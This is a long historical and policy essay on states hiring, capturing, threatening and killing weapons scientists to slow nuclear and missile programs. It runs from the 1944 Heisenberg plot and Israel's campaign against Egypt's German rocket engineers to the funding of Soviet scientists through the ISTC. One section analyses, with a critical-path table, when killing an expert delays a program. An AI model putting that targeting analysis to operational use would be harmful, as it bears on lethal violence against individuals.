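# Redirecting and Killing Weapons Scientists as Nonproliferation, and the Precedent for AI Expertise

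## Why weapons programs depend on people as well as materials

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states and groups that do not have them. Most of this effort focuses on materials, equipment and facilities. Inspectors count uranium, customs officers stop shipments of specialized equipment, and air forces occasionally bomb reactors or enrichment plants. A smaller part focuses on weapons scientists, meaning the scientists, engineers and technicians whose knowledge is useful for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. Since 1944 governments have captured, hired, interrogated and killed such people, and paid them to do other work. The best-known cases are the Western grants to Soviet weapons scientists after 1991, the questioning and hiring of Iraqi scientists, and the killing of Iranian scientists, covertly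 from 2007 and openly in the wars of 2025 and 2026. This history is now also relevant to proposals to control expertise in artificial intelligence as well as the chips that AI runs on.

### What a program consists of

A nuclear weapons program needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain the explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is typically less than 5 percent in power reactor fuel and about 90 percent in weapons-grade uranium. The program must then turn the fissile material into a working, deliverable weapon, a step called weaponization, and it needs a missile or aircraft to carry the weapon.

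Inspections and export controls concentrate on fissile material because it is hard to make and hard to hide. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the work force that built the American plutonium reactors in the Second World War peaked at 45,000, and the uranium plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity in a single year than Canada produced during the whole war. Material can also be counted. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a government declares its stocks of nuclear material and the related facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none is missing and look for undeclared work. Weaponization gives inspectors much less to look at. Much of it is calculation, work with explosives and precise machining, and it overlaps with work on conventional arms and even with mining.

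Iran's case shows that the time needed to enrich uranium for a bomb can fall sharply without a similar fall in the time needed for weaponization. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Under the limits that the 2015 nuclear deal placed on its declared enrichment plants, Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. US intelligence estimated that the remaining weaponization work would also take about a year, and assumed that Iran could do both at once. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran expanded its enrichment. By March 2022, the time needed to make the uranium had fallen to as little as one week, while the official estimate for weaponization was still about a year. (The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said "several months" in 2023, without giving his assumptions.)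 Nearly all the remaining time was therefore for weaponization, the part of the work that inspectors see least and that depends most on specialists.

### Tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can record and copy, such as text, drawings and computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and working with experts, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write a manual for it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis traces the idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi and gives an example from 1930s physics. E. O. Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, its machine for accelerating particles, but others often failed to build one until they hired someone who had worked with Lawrence.

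The last essay in *Knowing Machines*, written with Graham Spinardi and first published as a journal article in 1995, applies the idea to nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, almost all at Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. They kept to unclassified matters and asked about how designers work rather than the designs themselves.

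American weapons designers in the late 1980s relied on unwritten skill even though they had simulation programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world. Interviewees said they considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield of a test explosion came within 25 percent of it, and that sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers made up for the programs' limits with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a calculation to trust. Younger designers learned it from older ones over years of work on real tests. One man tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

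A newcomer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the trade. One interviewee said the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976; another put the late-1980s number closer to seventy. Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War, but the interviews support that figure only for the late 1980s. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that the head of the US agency in charge of the weapons said in 2005 that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding would fit in one bus.

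The first bomb also took more expertise than some physicists expected. Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought building a bomb would be easy once the plutonium was available. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory, guessed in 1942 that about six physicists could handle the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered around 3,000, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists had not foreseen.

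Copying an existing bomb design was also slow. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project took. Britain could call on more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but still needed five years. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan a design it had already tested, but Pakistani engineers still spent several years learning to build the weapon.

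MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify this argument. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and so had a reason to insist that judgment depends on testing. These designers had also worked on refined modern warheads, which leave far less margin for error than a crude bomb. Every program outside the United States also had to produce its own fissile material, so the years it took are a poor guide to how long the work on the weapon itself would take.

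Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* offers some contrary evidence. In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and by 1967 they had a credible design. But it existed only on paper, and the Soviet and British teams had had most of their trouble making the parts. Most likely, the outline of a simple bomb has long been explicit knowledge, while building one that works and improving it afterwards require tacit knowledge.

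MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from their interviews and histories that weapons-making skills are lost when nobody practices them. If the world stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough (they suggest two generations), a state that wanted them back could not simply follow the old drawings and would have to reinvent a good part of the work. This challenges the conventional view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the knowledge is already out. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) goes further and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one element in "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

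MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that later programs had an advantage over the first because they knew a bomb could be built. The Soviet government kept its bomb research small until 1945 and made it a top priority after Hiroshima, and the British test of 1952 helped persuade France that a bomb was within its means. Later programs also knew which routes had worked and could skip some of the others. Still, MacKenzie and Spinardi found that every later program took longer than the American one to build its first atomic bomb, often with fewer resources. The evidence that this knowledge saved time is stronger for the hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight.

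The barrier also weakens over time for other reasons. Civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work teach some of the same skills, and machines take over tasks that once required manual skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA, which at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and is now done by machines that laboratories can buy. He seems about right to conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a program but will probably make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

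### What a state can do about an expert

A government that wants to exploit this can employ the experts, restrict them, watch or question them, or kill them.

The usual form of employment is a redirection program, which pays or helps weapons scientists to do civilian work so that they neither build weapons nor sell their knowledge. The main example is the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, Russia and others created by a 1992 agreement to fund civilian work by former Soviet weapons scientists. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that nobody expected the scientists to forget what they knew; the money was meant to remove their reason to sell it. Restriction ranges from bans on travel, emigration, publication or certain jobs to detention, and keeps knowledge from spreading for as long as it lasts. Watching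 and questioning scientists can show a government or an inspectorate what a program has achieved and who is important to it, but do not by themselves slow any work.

The last measure is targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a chosen individual who is not in its custody. In June 2025, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark wrote for Georgia Tech that they had gathered data on nearly 100 instances of what they call "scientist targeting". Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, judged from earlier plots that states attempt such killings out of desperation, when they see a threat to their existence and no military or diplomatic way to meet it.

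These measures respond to different dangers. Grants and travel bans mainly address brain drain, the movement of experts abroad to states or groups seeking weapons, and they require either control over the country where the experts live or some cooperation from it. A state that kills scientists is usually trying to slow a program in a hostile country, whose staff it cannot employ or restrict.

### When acting on people should slow a program

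Removing an expert should matter most when few people have the expert's knowledge, replacements take a long time to train, written records are not enough to fill the gap, and a delay in the expert's work would delay the whole program. Judging by the American figures, even a very large program can have few such experts and need a long time to train more.

People disagree about how much of a weapons program's knowledge survives when its scientists are killed. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists during the twelve-day war of June 2025, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* rejects the common claim that knowledge cannot be destroyed. It says knowledge can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed". The institute thinks that because Iran was so afraid of leaks, probably only a few people knew how the most sensitive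 parts of the program fitted together. Agahi holds that killing experts leaves intact the scientific system that produced them and everything they had already taught others. The two positions are about different kinds of knowledge. Secrecy that keeps a design from leaking also limits how many deputies can learn it, while general training in nuclear physics and engineering spreads through universities. Outsiders can seldom tell which kind a given program is short of.

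A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date. A delay to other tasks does not move that date until their spare time is used up. Suppose a program starts producing fissile material, which takes 24 months, and at the same time starts designing and making the other components, which takes 15. Final assembly needs both and takes another 3 months, so the program finishes in month 27 and the component work has 9 months to spare. If the chief designer dies and the component work is delayed, that delay moves the finishing date only if it exceeds 9 months.

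| Case | Material ready (month) | Components ready (month) | Weapon finished (month) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 24 | 15 | 27 | – |
| Death costs the designers 6 months | 24 | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Death costs the designers 12 months | 24 | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| Material takes only 2 months, no death | 2 | 15 | 18 | – |
| Material takes only 2 months, death costs 6 months | 2 | 21 | 24 | 6 |

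A scientist's death that sets weapon design back six months does not delay the weapon if the program will still be waiting for fissile material when the delayed design is finished. If the material is already available, the death delays the weapon by six months. Iran moved from something like the first situation toward the second as its enrichment grew.

*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown et al., 2009) models a contest between a state that wants its first few weapons as soon as possible and an opponent with limited means who wants to delay them. In a small example, Brown et al. show that the best task to attack can lie off the critical path, if the attack can delay it long enough to use up its spare time and still set the project back more than any attack on the path would. The model also lets the builder see each attack and rearrange the plan to limit the damage. A real program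 can do the same by moving people from other work or changing the order of tasks, so an attack generally delays the team it hits by more than it delays the weapon.

### The missing comparison

It is hard to tell whether redirecting or killing weapons scientists has worked, because success means that something did not happen. A physicist who took a Western grant and never worked on a foreign bomb may never have intended to. A program that has no weapon by the date its enemies feared may have been delayed by the loss of its experts, or by sanctions, sabotage or bad management, or its leaders may have decided to hold back. According to US intelligence, Iran halted its weapons program in late 2003, and in 2025 the agencies still judged that its leader had not reauthorized it. The killings of Iranian scientists began after the halt, so the fact that Iran has no bomb is not, on its own, evidence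 that they worked.

To show that an intervention worked, researchers need to compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, and good comparisons are scarce. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the historical record supports no estimate of the most obvious baseline, the time an undisturbed program takes, even for the design work alone. Programs are few and secret, and they differ widely in funding and urgency. Researchers therefore rely on partial substitutes, such as comparing scientists who received grants with similar ones who did not, comparing a program's pace before and after a scientist's death, or studying documents and interviews that become available after a regime falls.

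Recent cases are no easier to assess. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025 and still had not been able to inspect the bombed nuclear sites in spring 2026. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the effect of the 2025 and 2026 airstrikes on Iran's ability to produce nuclear weapons as "unclear".

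## How states captured, hired and killed weapons scientists, 1944 to 1990

Historians know more about the older cases than about Iran's because some archives have opened and some of the participants have talked. The Egyptian case of the 1960s is especially useful because Israel used threats and bombs against the same group of engineers that West Germany tried to win over with job offers.

### German scientists after 1944

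The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Houghton writes in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence from 1942 to 1949 that the bomb made scientists' abilities, for the first time in history, a key part of judging the threat a country posed. The project's intelligence staff also judged Japan by its scientists. They did not worry about a Japanese bomb, partly because American physicists who knew their leading Japanese colleagues thought too few people there could do the work.

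Germany did have the people, above all the theoretical physicist Werner Heisenberg. In autumn 1942 the émigré physicists Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe suggested kidnapping him on a visit to Switzerland. *Overview* (Tobey 2020), an updated version of Tobey's 2012 article, describes what followed, relying mainly on Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*. Officials ignored the suggestion for more than a year. Then the Danish physicist Niels Bohr reached the Allies with a sketch that Heisenberg had given him. Bohr thought it showed a weapon, though it most likely showed a reactor. Oppenheimer assured General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that the sketch did not show a workable bomb, but Groves still turned to the OSS, the wartime American intelligence agency. By February 1944 its officers had a plan to seize Heisenberg in Switzerland, parachute with him into the Mediterranean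 and meet a submarine there. They were to kill him if the Germans were about to recapture him.

The OSS shelved that plan before it had located Heisenberg. In November 1944 it learned that he would visit Zurich the next month, and it sent Moe Berg, a former major league baseball catcher. It ordered Berg to put Heisenberg "hors de combat" if he gave any sign that a German bomb was close, and apparently left that decision to Berg alone. Berg attended Heisenberg's lecture with a pistol in his pocket and heard no such sign. At a dinner later that week, Heisenberg lamented that Germany was going to lose the war, and the Americans lost interest in killing him.

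Berg's mission had probably lost its purpose by the time he reached Zurich. Groves had also set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers, intelligence officers and scientists that followed the front through Italy, France and Germany to find out how far enemy science had got. By about then, the Alsos scientists had concluded that Germany's nuclear work was still experimental and that there was no threat of a German bomb, so killing Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in Germany, would not have delayed one. Bethe said in 1993 that his own proposal had "made no sense" by 1944 for the same reason. Tobey adds that several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with Heisenberg and still tended to overestimate his part in the German program.

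Alsos also had to reach the scientists before anyone else did. In the last days of the war in Europe, its commander, Boris Pash, led a force into a part of southwest Germany that the Allies had assigned to the French army. His men dismantled an experimental reactor and took away the leading physicists. The British then held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, from July 1945 to January 1946, and secretly recorded their conversations to learn how close Germany had come to a bomb. The recordings fitted what Alsos had already concluded. When the news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it.

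The Allies kept these ten scientists out of everyone else's reach for about eight months by capturing and interning them. They then let the scientists go home to the western zones of Germany and relied on their goodwill. An undated American document released by the CIA reports that German scientists were complaining about housing, research space and the lack of foreign journals. It urges more help for individual scientists so that they would stay well disposed to the United States.

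The competition for rocket specialists was more open. Through the program later known as Paperclip, the United States brought in more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians, most famously Wernher von Braun and much of the team that had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The American government wanted to use their skills and to keep them from the Soviet Union. Many stayed for good. Physics Today's *Physicists as reparations* includes a 1952 photograph of European scientists swearing allegiance to the United States at an Army laboratory in New Jersey.

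Soviet recruiters also began with offers. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, they slipped into the American zone in 1945 and promised specialists high salaries, food rations and the chance to stay in Germany, which the Americans would not match. Few accepted, but Helmut Gröttrup, a leading expert on the V-2's flight control system, did. The Soviets kept their promise for about a year. In October 1946, in an operation known as Osoaviakhim, Soviet forces put more than 2,000 German specialists, including Gröttrup, and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. Others later went by choice. American Heritage's *Brain Drain* is a first-hand account by someone who wrote weekly reports, from spring 1947 to August 1948, on scientists leaving the western zones. Food allowances there had fallen as low as 950 calories a day, and colleagues in the Soviet Union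 were writing letters about how well they lived.

Neither side denied the other much by capturing German scientists. The Soviet Union flew a copy of the V-2 in 1948, sent most of its German rocket specialists home in the early 1950s, and in 1957 tested an intercontinental missile before the United States had one that worked. It also found its own German nuclear specialists, who helped mainly with producing and enriching uranium. Around the end of the war it seized a large stock of uranium, which by the Soviets' own account saved them at least a year. The design of the first Soviet bomb came from Fuchs. The physicists held at Farm Hall had never got a reactor to work, so it is hard to see how holding them set back the Soviet program.

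### Egypt's rockets and the Israeli campaign

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, concluded from the Suez war of 1956 that rockets could let Egypt match Israel militarily, but the country had almost nobody who could build them. West Germany had rocket specialists but little work for them, because it had agreed not to build rockets with a range of more than 32 kilometers. From 1958, two companies owned by the arms dealer Hassan Kamil advertised in German and Austrian newspapers and recruited up to 600 specialists. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler 2014) gives the fullest account of what followed, using Austrian, German and Swiss archives.

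Most of the recruits built jet aircraft at Helwan, south of Cairo. A much smaller group developed rockets at a plant called Factory 333. Riegler counts at most 20 Germans there, while Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, excerpted in The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, puts the number at about 35. Some of the group had worked on the V-2, and most came from a research institute in Stuttgart that the West German transport ministry helped fund.

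That ministry made the first attempt to get them back in 1961, when the minister demanded that the institute dismiss everyone involved in Egypt. The institute's founder, Eugen Sänger, gave up his Egyptian work and later received a chair in West Berlin. The other rocket researchers moved to Cairo permanently. The ministry had threatened their jobs at home without offering them anything else, which, if anything, tied them more closely to Nasser.

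In July 1962 Egypt tested its rockets and paraded them through Cairo. A few weeks later the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, photographed an order from Wolfgang Pilz, who led the German scientists, for parts for 900 missiles. The Mossad's head, Isser Harel, thought Egypt could not start mass production because the guidance system barely worked, and that it would never fix the problem without the Germans. Bergman writes that Harel therefore planned to kidnap or kill them.

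The campaign, known as Operation Damocles, began with threatening letters. In September 1962 Heinz Krug, who ran the Munich company that bought parts for the rockets, disappeared. According to Bergman, Israeli agents abducted him, questioned him in Israel for months and then shot him, although he had offered to work for them. In November a letter bomb badly injured Pilz's secretary, and the next day a parcel bomb at Factory 333 killed five Egyptian workers and injured ten more. In February 1963 a gunman in the German border town of Lörrach shot at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, whose woolen scarf stopped the bullet. None of these attacks killed a rocket scientist. Krug was a buyer, and the Mossad mostly learned from him how the project was organized.

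Some popular stories about the campaign are doubtful. Mosaic's *The Nazi Who Became a Mossad Agent* (2016) repeats a claim that Otto Skorzeny, a former SS commando whom the Mossad recruited, mailed the bomb that killed the five workers. But an account that Riegler cites dates Skorzeny's recruitment to August 1963, nine months after the explosion. Riegler says that Wolfgang Lotz, an Israeli spy in Cairo, sent some of the parcels. He warns that most books on the operation give few references and that some of their authors are close to Israel's security establishment.

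The campaign collapsed after two arrests in Switzerland. On March 2, 1963, an Israeli agent, Joseph Ben-Gal, and an Austrian, Otto Joklik, met the adult children of Paul Goercke, one of the rocket experts, in a Basel hotel. Ben-Gal told Goercke's daughter that nobody could guarantee her father's safety unless she flew to Egypt within three days and persuaded him to stop work by the end of the month. The Swiss authorities were listening in and arrested both men. West Germany asked for their extradition, but Switzerland refused and tried them itself. In June a Basel court convicted them of coercion and sentenced each to two months. The sentences were light partly because the court accepted that Ben-Gal believed his country was in mortal danger.

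That belief rested partly on Joklik's claims. He had worked for Egypt for about four months in 1962, then offered his services to the Israelis. He told them that Egypt was planning radioactive warheads and two atomic bombs. His academic record was largely untraceable. After his arrest, Israel's defense ministry and armed forces reviewed the threat at the urging of Shimon Peres, the deputy defense minister. They found no evidence that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction, and decided that Joklik was a charlatan. In the meantime, Harel had persuaded three Israeli journalists to investigate the scientists, and their articles had caused near hysteria in Israel.

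The arrests also came at a bad time for Israel's diplomacy, because West Germany was secretly supplying it with weapons and had promised it $500 million in credit. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, the publicity endangered efforts to improve relations between the two countries, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion halted the operation. Harel resigned on March 25.

### Job offers, unpaid salaries and the engineers' departure

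The West German government had said since 1962 that it had no legal means to stop citizens from signing private contracts abroad. On March 26, 1963, the day after Harel resigned, the senior official Hans Globke told a meeting at the chancellery that the constitution made a new law unlikely, but that they could try to find the scientists other work. Proposals for a law failed. Riegler shows that the foreign ministry feared Arab governments would respond by recognizing East Germany. Officials in Bonn also expected Nasser to bring in experts from the Soviet bloc to replace any Germans who left.

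Austria, whose citizens worked mainly on the aircraft engines, took the same legal position. Its foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, talked of asking Austrian industry to make them tempting offers. In 1965 the head of the engine group, Ferdinand Brandner, was cutting his team by half because Egypt had run out of foreign currency. He offered Kreisky the names of 50 returning workers so that nationalized firms could hire them.

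Some time after the Basel trial, the engineers in Cairo still sounded confident. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reported that leading members of the group denied that higher salaries had lured anyone away and said two Germans were applying for every vacancy. The engineers had good reason to promote the project, but the first large wave of departures that Riegler records, about 100 people, came only in spring 1964, a year after the attacks had stopped.

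By then, Egypt was failing to pay some salaries and was trying to stop people from leaving. It had also fallen out with Kamil over money, and after it ended his contract, he told the scientists to go home. Rocket work was now available in West Germany, which was enlarging its test site at Lampoldshausen and had joined a European program to build a satellite launcher. Both projects offered good pay and conditions. Goercke and six others left Egypt's rocket program for Germany, while Pilz stayed until 1965.

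Press reports at the time gave a similar mix of reasons. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* relayed unconfirmed reports that Bonn and other Western governments were quietly arranging well-paid jobs, and that 60 percent of the staff at one aircraft factory had given notice. The agency's later *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets*, evidently from 1965, said at least 80 people had returned in five months. It attributed this to Egypt's shortage of hard currency, financial inducements from the German government and industry, and low morale after Bonn decided to open diplomatic relations with Israel.

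Historians disagree about how much the violence contributed to the program's decline. Bergman, quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, writes that nearly all the scientists accepted West German job offers, "perhaps in fear for their lives". Riegler thinks the Mossad's sabotage played little part. He attributes the decline to Egypt's lack of an industrial base for such weapons, along with technical problems, shortages of skilled staff and cost overruns.

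Riegler's explanation fits the timing better. It also fits the aircraft engineers, who left in large numbers even though the known attacks concentrated on the rocket project. Fear may still have made a safe job in Germany more attractive, particularly to Goercke, whose family the agents had approached directly. No source separates the effect of fear from that of jobs and pay. But the threats alone, in 1962 and early 1963, did not empty Factory 333. Most of its senior staff left once they had similar work to go to and their employer had stopped paying reliably.

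Egypt lost its senior German rocket experts in 1964 and 1965 and failed to replace them. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* reported that Nasser was still looking for other Germans after Pilz slipped out of the country. By June 1967 the West German foreign ministry was hearing that the last foreign rocket experts would soon leave and that the Egyptian technicians did not know enough to carry on. The rockets still had no working guidance and played no part in that month's war. Harel was right that the project depended on the Germans, but it is far from clear that they would have succeeded if they had stayed.

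Egypt then bought Soviet Scud missiles and MiG fighters after failing to build its own. In 1969 it dismissed Brandner and his remaining staff because importing MiGs was cheaper. Some Israeli officials had seen an advantage in letting Egypt's weak program continue. Austrian diplomats reported in March 1965 that Abba Eban, later Israel's foreign minister, thought it would be clumsy to hire away or eliminate the Austrian aircraft experts, because Nasser was wasting his money on them and could probably get better ones from East Germany.

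### Two killings connected with Iraq

On June 14, 1980, someone beat Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian engineer who led Iraq's nuclear program, to death in a Paris hotel room. France was then building a large research reactor, Osirak, near Baghdad. Tobey notes that nobody ever identified the killer. Journalists have generally blamed the Mossad, though Israel has not acknowledged killing him. The circumstantial case is fairly strong, because Israel was also trying to stop the reactor by other means. According to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the Mossad allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and his firm that year as a warning to Europeans working on the Iraqi project.

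Work on the reactor continued after el-Meshad's death, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981. The airstrike suggests that Israel's government did not think the killing had solved its problem. Iraq responded with a larger, secret program to enrich uranium, which ran until the Gulf War of 1991. Within about a year and a half of el-Meshad's death, Iraq had someone else to put in charge, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar. Saddam Hussein's government had been detaining Jafar when el-Meshad was killed, and released him to lead the new program.

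A gunman shot and killed Gerald Bull, a Canadian expert on long-range artillery, outside his Brussels apartment in March 1990. The police ruled out robbery because he still had $20,000 in his pocket. Bull was designing a giant gun for Iraq, called Project Babylon, and had reportedly advised Iran too. It is less clear who killed Bull than who killed el-Meshad. Most writers suspect the Mossad, but Bull had dealt with several governments that might have wanted him dead, and nobody has stood trial for the murder.

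Project Babylon ended soon afterwards. Iraq had already built and fired a smaller version of the gun, but the full-size one depended on Bull's design work and on barrel sections from European steelmakers. In April 1990, about three weeks after Bull's murder, British customs officers seized the last of the British-made sections at a port in northeast England, and other countries stopped further parts. Without Bull, the gun might have failed even with all its parts, but Iraq never received them all. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors supervised the destruction of what was left.

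## Paying Soviet weapons scientists for civilian work, 1991 to 2001

Egypt lost its German engineers partly because it stopped paying them reliably. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that Soviet weapons scientists would leave for the same reason, in far larger numbers. The scientists might move to states such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea, or sell them what they knew. Between 1994 and early 2001, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other donors put more than $300 million into civilian research by these scientists through two international centers. The US Department of Energy also ran two programs of its own.

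### Unpaid scientists in closed cities

Ten closed cities formed the core of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. They did not appear on public maps until 1992, and even then outsiders needed permission to enter. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), gives Russian estimates that about 760,000 people lived in these cities and about 122,000 worked in their main nuclear enterprises.

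The state had paid for nearly all of this work, and it ran out of money. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), many research institutes were getting only 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets, and salaries often went unpaid for months. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) puts senior scientists' pay in 1992 at less than $50 a month. By the mid-1990s, a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month.

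Scientists who did get paid often had little to work with. At the Ioffe physics institute in St. Petersburg, the share of spending that went to salaries rose from 25 percent in 1991 to 65 percent in 1995, while the share for research and equipment fell from 40–50 percent to 5–7 percent. The director said the whole budget had shrunk to about 5 percent of its 1991 value.

In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself. Theodore Gerber writes in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, that Nechai's staff had gone unpaid for more than five months and that he could no longer bear being unable to fix this.

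In 1992, newspapers predicted a mass exodus of weapons scientists. Laura Holgate, who later headed Russian nuclear programs at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, told the International Reporting Project that people in her field were "literally worried about these people picking up stakes and going to bad places". In 1993 Schweitzer came across some evidence of a market, a leaflet from a Hong Kong company that offered to supply Soviet experts on rockets, missiles and nuclear weapons. The company said it had files on hundreds of them. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had hired them.

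### How many scientists mattered

In the early 1990s, the usual estimate in Washington was that about 500 people capable of leading a weapons program posed a serious risk: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 chemical and biological scientists. Schweitzer thought the estimate was far too low. He argued that most states that wanted weapons already had program leaders and were looking for narrower specialists, above all engineers and technicians with weaponization experience. He counted about 60,000 such people, of whom 30,000 had worked in aerospace, 20,000 in the nuclear complex and 10,000 on chemical and biological weapons.

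The number mattered because the first American contribution to the ISTC, $25 million, would have come to $50,000 each for 500 people but only about $400 each for 60,000. Schweitzer had been the ISTC's first director, so he had some incentive to see a large problem. But his argument fits the history of the early bomb programs, in which making the parts was harder than working out the basic design. The donors also ended up closer to his view than to Washington's, and spread their money widely.

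### Two years of delay

In 1991, Germany became the first Western country to propose an international program to support the scientists. The European Community soon took Germany's place in the talks, and on November 27, 1992 it signed the agreement creating the ISTC with the United States, Russia and Japan.

The Russian parliament then held up the agreement. Opponents said that diplomatic status would let the center's foreign staff spy without fear of punishment, and that its rights to monitor and audit projects would give foreigners access to sensitive sites. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, add that the agreement might have avoided this fight if the Europeans had not first spent part of 1992 translating it into all their official languages. (Alessi was the original American member of the ISTC's board, and Lehman was its chairman.) President Boris Yeltsin dissolved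 the parliament in October 1993. That December the four parties signed a protocol that let the center start work without ratification, and it opened in Moscow in March 1994.

By then, senior scientists had been earning very little for at least two years. Some other help had arrived sooner. American weapons laboratories began joint work with their Russian counterparts almost as soon as the Soviet Union broke up, but could offer little money. The International Science Foundation, set up in 1992, quickly made more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500, mainly to scientists in basic research.

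The ISTC grew slowly. The number of senior weapons scientists working on projects funded by the US State Department rose from 333 in 1995 to a peak of 6,824 in 1999. The mass exodus predicted in 1992 never happened, but ISTC grants cannot explain why scientists stayed in the first two years, except perhaps for some who hoped to get one.

Officials on both sides expected the crisis to last only a few years, after which the Russian economy would provide permanent jobs. Schweitzer describes the doctrine as keeping the scientists too busy to look for work in dangerous places. The United States planned to phase out its funding by 2003.

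### How an ISTC grant worked

Teams of scientists proposed the projects. Each team listed its members and their specialties in a proposal and sent it through their institute to their own government, which had to approve the project and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), the most detailed account of the process, notes that the State Department could not check these certificates independently. The approval requirement also gave Russia a veto. Four biological weapons institutes under its defense ministry never submitted a proposal, so the donors could not reach their scientists.

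The center's staff checked that the proposal had a proper work plan and sent it to the funding parties. Each party chose its own projects, because the founders had decided against a common pool of money. The United States reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year from the Moscow center and its sister center in Ukraine. Officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy first looked for conflicts with US policy, such as an institute's links with Iran. American scientists judged the quality of the research and checked that senior weapons scientists made up at least half of the team. The United States relaxed this condition only when it shared the cost with another donor. Officials also looked for possible military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

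Many good proposals still failed for lack of money. Before the Moscow center's board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found 92 acceptable, but funded only 31.

After the board approved a project, the center and the team agreed on a detailed work plan and budget. A donor could ask for changes at this point, such as an American collaborator or more trips to the West. The team then started work, filled in timesheets and sent financial reports every quarter. The center checked the reports and paid the grants directly into the scientists' own bank accounts.

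Senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The institute could receive at most 10 percent of the project's cost for overhead such as heating and electricity. Paying people directly mattered because institutes generally used new money from other sources to pay overdue wages. The institute's director still had some control over a grant holder's total pay, since he could move that person's ordinary salary to someone else.

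The project agreement gave the center's staff access to the project's laboratories, people, equipment and records. The staff visited at least once during each project, interviewed scientists in confidence and compared their timesheets with the accounts. The US Defense Department's contract auditors carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000 and took technical experts along on 44 of them.

Most of the problems they found were small. Officials at the Ukrainian center said their worst case was a scientist who charged for time he spent in the hospital and paid the money back. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had done the work they charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute dealt with the problem.

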